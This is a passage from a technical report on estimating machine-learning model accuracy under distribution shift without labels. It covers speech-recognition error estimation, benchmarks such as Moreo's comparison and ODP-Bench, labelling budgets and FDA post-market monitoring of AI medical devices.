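| Medical consultations | 18.7 / 12.0 | 13.5 / 13.2 | 16.2 / 13.4 | 42.0 / 41.8 |
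| Air traffic control | 64.7 / 73.9 | 28.3 / 35.7 | 30.4 / 35.5 | 121.1 / 125.4 |
| Accented speeches | 19.2 / 18.1 | 17.9 / 10.2 | 23.2 / 12.1 | 157.0 / 59.3 |

Eight of the 164 estimates were off by ten points or more, although according to the abstract all were within ten points of the truth. The estimate for SpeechLLM on accented speeches was off by 98 points. The estimates can also mislead users choosing a recogniser. On medical consultations, Whisper is slightly better than Parakeet according to the estimates, but its true WER is five points higher.

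Nearly all the information came from the second recogniser. In a separate test, the predicted number of errors per clip was off by about one word with it and by more than three words without it. Removing the audio-text similarity made almost no difference. The prediction error also depended on the quality of the second recogniser. It was about 1.4 words with Whisper large-v3 and 2.1 words with a recogniser whose own average WER was 51%. Using five good recognisers instead of one reduced the error slightly, to about 0.9 words.

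Results would probably be worse without any correct transcripts. Waheed and colleagues divide the predicted number of errors by the length of the correct transcript, which a user wouldn't have. A user could substitute the length of the second recogniser's transcript, but this would add some error.

The method needs labelled speech to fit the regression, although 1,000 clips were enough. It also requires the two recognisers to make different mistakes. If both replace the name of a new drug with the same common word, the comparison shows no error. The WER could therefore be much higher than estimated in a new domain with many unfamiliar names.

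### Checking a transcript against the sound

A text-to-speech model can compare a transcript with the audio without any labelled data from the target. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Read What You Hear*, introduced READ, which uses such a model to calculate how likely the recorded sounds would be if someone were reading the transcript aloud:

READ = −log P(audio | transcript).

A low value means the transcript fits the audio. READ is a sum over short stretches of that audio, so a sudden increase also shows roughly where a mistake is.

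For each recording, Li and colleagues used READ to choose among five candidate transcripts from Whisper large-v3. This reduced the WER from 15.0% to 11.9% on phone conversations, and from 2.1% to 1.9% on clear audiobooks. READ was especially useful in noise. When the noise was as loud as the speech, using READ to choose among four recognisers for each segment gave a WER of 4.9% on audiobooks, compared with 6.8% for the best single recogniser.

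READ can rank transcripts of the same recording, but it doesn't give an error rate. Its score depends on the length of the recording, and the user would need labelled speech to learn which scores correspond to which word error rates. It also can't distinguish words that sound the same, such as "born" and "borne", and it may fail on accents or languages that the text-to-speech model doesn't handle well.

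### Signals from inside the recogniser

A user with access to the recogniser can use its confidence in each word to estimate accuracy, but this confidence is often unreliable. *OpenWER* found at best a moderate correlation between confidence and whether the word was correct. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) uses the recogniser's alternative transcripts to improve these confidence scores. On conversational speech, it reduced the average gap between token confidence and accuracy from 13.6 to 1.9 points. The researchers trained both the recogniser and the confidence model on labelled speech from the same dataset, so this result doesn't show how well the method works in a new domain.

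Even perfectly calibrated word confidence misses deletions, because the recogniser gives no confidence score for a word it leaves out. If it drops three words of a ten-word sentence and gets the other seven right with 100% confidence, its average confidence is 100% but its word error rate (WER) is 30%.

Word confidence may also miss hallucinations, in which a recogniser writes fluent text that nobody spoke, such as during a silence. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tests several ways to find them in Whisper's transcripts. Detectors that used only text worked well when they could compare the transcript with the correct one, but did far worse without it. A detector that used Whisper's internal features reached an F1 score of 0.62 without correct transcripts.

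*Beyond Transcription* (2025) used a speech recogniser's internal features to separate error-free transcripts from those with a high WER, with 83.6% accuracy on one dataset. This task is easier than estimating the WER because the test left out transcripts with only a few errors. Both detectors need labelled examples for training and access to the recogniser's internal features. Users who buy transcription as an online service usually don't have that access.

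## Testing an estimate before relying on it

A method that did well in a published test may fail on another model or another type of distribution shift, so users should test it on their own model with old labelled data and, if possible, a few labels from the target data.

### A test procedure

1. **Replay known changes.** The user collects labelled samples from past changes that resemble the expected one, such as other hospitals, earlier months or older cameras. They hide the labels, estimate the accuracy on each sample, and compare the estimates with the true values.
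2. **Compare with no change.** The user also calculates the error from assuming that the source accuracy still holds. A method with a larger error than this is not worth using.
3. **Try every plausible assumption.** On the real target, the user computes one estimate for each type of shift that the records don't rule out, and reports the lowest and highest.
4. **Label a few target examples.** The user picks them at random and checks whether the model's accuracy on them fits the estimates.

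Suppose a hospital group wants to use a model at a new hospital. The model's source accuracy is 88%, and the group has labelled scans from five hospitals that adopted it earlier. The numbers in the table are invented and are in per cent, except for average errors, which are in percentage points.

| Earlier hospital | True accuracy | No change | DoC | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 88 | 87 | 85 |
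| B | 81 | 88 | 84 | 87 |
| C | 84 | 88 | 83 | 88 |
| D | 74 | 88 | 80 | 86 |
| E | 87 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Average error | | 5.6 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

Importance weighting is hardly better than assuming no change, so either the weights are poor or the hospitals differ in more than their mix of patients. Difference of confidences (DoC) does better, but its largest error was at hospital D, where accuracy fell most and the estimate was six points too high. An average error can hide this pattern, so the user should look at each hospital's error and note whether the estimate was too high or too low.

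At the new hospital, suppose DoC gives 82%, importance weighting 86% and a label-shift method 79%. The group should report the range from 79% to 86%, along with the past errors. Doctors then label 100 random scans, and the model is right on 76 of them. The 95% margin is about eight points, so the true accuracy is probably between 68% and 84%. This is evidence against the estimate of 86%, but 100 labels are too few to show which of the other two is more accurate. If the hospital requires at least 75%, it needs more labels to tell whether the model meets that requirement.

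The replay should use samples about as large as the real target sample, because small samples add chance error. A user who tries many methods should choose one on some of the past changes and measure its error on the others, because the method that scores best among many does so partly by luck. Artificial changes are a poor substitute for real ones, because many methods do better on artificial changes.

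The source accuracy also needs checking if the model may have seen the source sample in training, as with large models trained on web data. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies an evaluator who sees only the model's outputs on such a sample, and proves that the evaluator can measure accuracy reliably only if a small number of distinct inputs make up most of the distribution. Otherwise the model may have memorised the answers, which would make any estimate based on its source accuracy too high.

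### Moreo's comparison under two kinds of shift

Moreo tested the same estimators under covariate shift and label shift, always with two classes and target samples of 250 examples.

For covariate shift, the task was to classify reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from IMDb (films, by ordinary users), Rotten Tomatoes (films, short texts by critics) and Yelp (businesses). Each site served as the source for the other two, which gave six source-target pairs. The classifiers were the language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. For each pair, Moreo drew 100 target samples, starting with reviews from the source site only and gradually replacing them with reviews from the target site.

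For label shift, Moreo used ten tables of 1,473 to 5,473 rows from the UCI repository, a standard collection of datasets. He drew 100 target samples from each table, choosing each sample's share of positives at random between 0% and 100%. The classifiers were logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a neural network.

The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged from Moreo's results for each dataset and classifier.

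| Test | No change | ATC | DoC | LEAP | Adapted class-proportion method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, source IMDb | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Reviews, source Rotten Tomatoes | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Reviews, source Yelp | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Reviews, all pairs | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Ten tables, label shift | 11.3 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | Not tested |

LEAP, which estimates the full table of true and predicted labels, had the lowest average error under label shift. It beat DoC by only 0.1 points on average, but it also did better in a statistical test that compared the methods sample by sample. The gain over assuming no change could be very large. For logistic regression on a dataset with only 2.1% positive examples, the average error was 32.6 points when assuming no change and 3.1 with LEAP.

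These conditions suited LEAP, which Moreo helped to develop. The sampling produced an exact label shift, and the share of positives often changed far more than it would in most deployments. If the share had changed less, assuming no change would have looked better. DoC also had an advantage, because Moreo used its learned version and trained it on source samples with varied class proportions, which, as he acknowledges, gave it examples of the right type of shift.

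LEAP failed when the classifier was bad. For naive Bayes on the yeast table, LEAP's average error was 32.5 points, worse than the 27.3 points from assuming no change. That classifier was only 30% accurate and probably labelled nearly every example positive, which makes the confusion matrix almost singular. With nearest neighbours, ATC had an average error of about 13 points, hardly better than assuming no change, probably because this classifier could return only 11 different probabilities, which left ATC with many ties.

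On the reviews, LEAP was not significantly better than assuming no change. All three review datasets have equal numbers of positives and negatives, so LEAP had no change in class proportions to correct. Moreo also tried a version of LEAP with a class-proportion estimator meant for covariate shift, but that version's average error was higher, at 6.3 points.

DoC, ATC and the adapted class-proportion method did best on the reviews, with no significant difference between the three. Moreo built the adapted method from probabilistic classify and count, which estimates the share of positives as the average probability of a positive. It splits the target into the n₊ examples that the model labels positive and the n₋ that it labels negative. If p₊ and p₋ are the estimated shares of true positives in the two groups, then

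estimated accuracy = [p₊ n₊ + (1 − p₋) n₋] / (n₊ + n₋).

Suppose a model labels 150 of 250 reviews positive, with an average positive probability of 0.9, and the other 100 negative, with an average positive probability of 0.2. The estimate is that 135 of the positive labels and 80 of the negative labels are correct, for an accuracy of 215/250 = 86%. This equals the model's average confidence unless the user recalibrates the probabilities in each group.

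The method depends heavily on how well calibrated the model is. For RoBERTa, with Yelp as the source and Rotten Tomatoes as the other site, the method's error was 2.4 points, compared with 11.3 for assuming that accuracy did not change. For BERT, with Rotten Tomatoes as the source and IMDb as the other site, its error was 9.1 points, compared with 2.4 for assuming no change. A user could not have predicted from either result which method would do best in the other case.

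The size of the change in accuracy explains most of the differences between the sources. Models trained on Yelp lost 10 to 21 points when the test reviews came entirely from one of the film sites, so estimators had a large drop to detect. Models trained on Rotten Tomatoes had nearly the same accuracy on all three sites, and no method in the table beat simply using the source accuracy as the estimate. Chance explains most of that baseline's 2.5-point error, because with 250 examples and an accuracy of 70%, the accuracy on a sample differs from the long-run accuracy by 2.3 points on average.

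No method fully corrected for the larger shifts, and errors generally grew as the share of reviews from the other site increased. The averages include samples with few such reviews, so they understate the error when all the reviews come from the other site.

### Whether mixing review sites is covariate shift

Moreo argues that the review tests did simulate covariate shift. Standard calibration did worst when models trained on Yelp reviews were tested on film reviews, where the topics differ most, and calibration methods designed for covariate shift did better there. This is good evidence that the shift affected the models, but it doesn't show that P(y | x) stayed the same.

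The equal class proportions rule out an ordinary label shift between the sites, but the same words can mean different things on different sites. "It made me cry" is probably praise for a film and a complaint about a dentist. The labels also come from different sources. For Yelp, Moreo counted one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, and dropped the three-star reviews. Under another site's rules, a lukewarm review might belong to a different class or to none.

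The text of a long review usually reveals which site it came from, so there is little support overlap and the covariate-shift assumption is of little use. The shift is more accurately described as a move to a new domain with fixed class proportions. DoC's success on this realistic problem is not evidence that it works for covariate shifts in general. Testing that claim would require reweighting examples from a single source, so that P(y | x) stays fixed by design.

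### Ranking models in ODP-Bench

ODP-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, covers far more kinds of distribution shift. It tests ten methods on 29 target datasets with 1,444 trained models. All but two of the datasets contain images, and the shifts include artificial corruptions, new camera locations, different hospitals and different artistic styles.

For each dataset, Yu and colleagues scored a set of models with each method and compared the order of the scores with the order of the true accuracies. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

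ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The table shows results for five of the ten methods. Agreement is based on how often different models give the same label. The last column shows how many of all ten methods had a correlation above 0.7, the level that Yu and colleagues call effective.

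| Dataset | Change | ATC | DoC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
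| Camelyon17 | Other hospitals | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Spurious cue removed | 0.22 | 0.83 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA | Spurious cue removed | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Spurious cue removed | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Artificial corruptions were easiest for most methods. On CIFAR-10-C, six of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.9. The number fell to three on CIFAR-100-C, two on ImageNet-C and none on TinyImageNet-C. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier papers tested mostly on such corruptions, so those papers' results may make the methods look more reliable than they are. However, nine methods were also effective on the real changes in NICO++, perhaps because its new backgrounds change the images much more than they change the relation between image and label.

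The worst results were on datasets with a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. In CelebA, models classify whether a person has blond hair, and most of the blond people in the training images are women. The target contains only blond men, and models tend to label them "not blond" with high confidence because they have learned to use sex as a cue. The Waterbirds target contains only waterbirds on land, and the CheXpert target contains only chest X-rays of ill women. Three of the ten methods had a negative correlation on Waterbirds, three on CelebA and six on CheXpert.

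A score based on confidence can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose one model relies heavily on sex and is 95% confident about the blond men but right on 30% of them. Another relies on sex less and is 80% confident but right on 60%.

These three tests are extreme, because each target contains only the group on which models usually do worst, and therefore only one class. COTT and the related method COT assume that class proportions change little, and Yu and colleagues concede that testing them here may be unfair. But having only one class in the target does not explain every failure. Yu and colleagues also ranked models on one class at a time from PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches without such a strong cue, and the five methods they tested had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. A user who suspects a spurious cue should therefore measure the source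 accuracy for each combination of cue and label, for example on blond men, and reweight those groups if the target's proportions are known.

DoC did well in Moreo's comparison but was effective on only five of the 29 datasets in ODP-Bench. One reason may be that ODP-Bench, as Yu and colleagues describe it, scores models by the difference in confidence without adding the source accuracy. A model with 60% source accuracy and no fall in confidence would then rank above one with 90% source accuracy and a five-point fall, even though the full DoC estimates would be 60% and 85%.

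### Why a good ranking can hide a bad estimate

A rank correlation measures only how well the estimates order the models. Suppose three models have true accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, and a method estimates 85%, 90% and 95%. The rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is 15 points too high. Now suppose the true accuracies are 79%, 80% and 81%, and the estimates are 81%, 80% and 79%. The rank correlation is −1, but the average error is only 1.3 points.

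Talwar makes a similar distinction between benchmarking, which compares models, and evaluation, which measures how well one model does on the data of interest. He notes that image models had noticeably lower accuracy on newly collected images than on old benchmarks, but their ranking hardly changed. The old benchmarks were still useful for choosing a model, but not for predicting its accuracy on new images.

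Yu and colleagues chose a rank correlation because few of the methods return an accuracy and users often have several models to choose from. They prefer it to R², a measure of how closely points follow a straight line, because R² can be high even when the ranking is wrong. One method had an R² of 0.88 on paintings but a rank correlation of −0.91.

The benchmark is therefore most relevant to users choosing between models. A user with a single deployed model needs to know whether the estimate is close to the model's true accuracy and falls when that accuracy does. A low rank correlation across models is a warning for this user too, because it suggests that the score depends on something other than accuracy.

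### How many labels an estimate is worth

Labelling a random part of the target gives an unbiased estimate under any type of shift, provided the labels are correct. The following comparison uses the standard formula for random samples and does not come from a published test. If the accuracy is a and the user labels n examples, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a)/n).

At 80% accuracy, an estimate from 100 labeled examples has a standard error of four percentage points and a 95% margin of about eight. Its mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 3.2 points. The same calculation can be used to find how many labels would match the average error of a label-free method.

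| Average error of the label-free method | Random labels with the same average error | 95% margin with that many labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | About 1,020 | 2.5 points |
| 2 points | About 255 | 5 points |
| 3 points | About 113 | 7 points |
| 5 points | About 41 | 12 points |
| 6.5 points | About 24 | 16 points |

The last row matches the average error of FRAP, which checks an image classifier against an image-text model. Someone who can label 24 images can get an equally accurate estimate without assuming anything about the shift. They also know the margin of error, whereas FRAP's error on a new kind of shift can't be predicted from its published average.

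A label-free method with an error of one or two points would save much more work. Methods mostly achieve errors this small when the change is mild or the user knows its cause, and in those cases the source accuracy may be almost as good an estimate. The savings are also larger for rare classes. If 1% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 100 patients includes about one who has it. Measuring a recall of about 80% to within ten points takes about 61 ill patients, which means labeling about 6,100 patients chosen at random.

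A user doesn't have to choose between labels and the model's outputs. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, show how to use unlabelled examples to make an estimate from a few labels more precise. For accuracy, one version is

estimate = A + ω(C_all − C_lab),

where A is the accuracy on the labelled target examples, C_lab is the model's mean confidence on them, and C_all is its mean confidence on the whole target sample. The user calculates ω from the labelled examples, as the slope of a line that predicts whether the model is right from its confidence.

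Suppose the model is right on 78 of 100 labelled examples. Its mean confidence is 84% on these examples but 81% on the whole target, so they are probably a little easier than average. If ω is 0.5, the estimated accuracy is 78 + 0.5 × (81 − 84) = 76.5%.

With enough labels, this estimate is at least as precise as one from labels alone, even if the confidence is badly calibrated. The gain depends on how strongly confidence correlates with correctness. If the correlation is 0.4 and there are many unlabelled examples, the variance falls by 16%, so an estimate using 100 labels is as precise as one from about 119 labels alone. With a correlation of 0.7, it is as precise as one from about 196. The basic method requires labelled examples picked at random from the target. Zou and colleagues also give versions for covariate shift between the labelled and unlabelled examples, and for recall, false positive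 rate and AUC.

### When labels are out of reach

Twenty-four labels sound easy to get, but some users can't get them in time or at all:

- **Delay.** Paying an expert won't reveal any sooner whether a borrower will default. The lender should save each estimate and compare it with the true accuracy once the outcomes arrive. After a few rounds, it has its own record of how reliable the method is.
- **Cost.** Some labels require a biopsy or a panel of specialists. Others would require a test that carries risks for the patient.
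- **Privacy.** A supplier may not be allowed to see its customers' data. It can still ask the customer to run the estimator locally, or to label a small sample and share only the number of correct answers.
- **Many sites.** Labelling 100 examples a month at each of 200 hospitals means 20,000 labels a month. At five minutes each, that is almost 1,700 hours of work.

With many sites, label-free estimates can help decide where to label first. The user should also label examples at a few randomly chosen sites, because an estimator that misses a type of failure would not flag the sites where that failure occurs.

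Labels that happen to be available can't replace labels from a random sample. A bank, for example, sees chargebacks only on the payments it approved, and the model's accuracy on these can differ from its accuracy on the payments the bank declined.

### What to disclose

A reader can't judge an estimated accuracy of 82% without knowing how the user got it. A report of such an estimate should state:

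- that it is an estimate, which measure it refers to, and the dates and sizes of the source and target samples
- the assumption about the shift and the evidence for it, such as records of new equipment or a change in the patients
- the method and its settings, and how many other methods the user tried
- the errors on past changes, including the largest one, next to the errors from assuming no change
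- the estimates under other plausible assumptions
- any warning signs, such as a small effective sample size, an impossible class proportion or target inputs unlike any in the source
- how many target examples someone labelled, how they chose them, and the accuracy on them.

For the new hospital in the first example, the result could read: "We estimate an accuracy of 79% to 86%, depending on the type of shift. At five earlier hospitals, the best method was off by up to six points. The model was right on 76 of 100 randomly chosen scans." This is more useful than "82%" because it shows that the model may fall short of the required 75%.

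### What the US medical-device regulator has said

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers to monitor how AI devices perform after release but has not settled how they should do it. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes a draft guidance in which the agency says manufacturers should generally have a plan for detecting and responding to changes in performance.

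FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers often test AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. The FDA asks which methods hospitals and manufacturers already use, including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs, how they balance expert review against automated monitoring, and what triggers a fuller evaluation. A label-free estimate could serve as such a trigger, but the document neither recommends nor rejects this use. The FDA states that the request is for discussion only and sets no expectations.

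According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has ordered the FDA to report whether it needs new authority to oversee how AI-enabled devices perform after deployment. The current system mainly evaluates a device at one point in time. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after release. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. An estimate that misses a fall in accuracy would do more harm under such a policy, because the evidence from before approval would be weaker. The discussion paper is not guidance, and RAPS, a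 professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that it drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has since commissioned a system to track the more than 1,600 AI devices now in use. Manufacturers need labelled results from many hospitals to test their estimators, and such a system could collect them.
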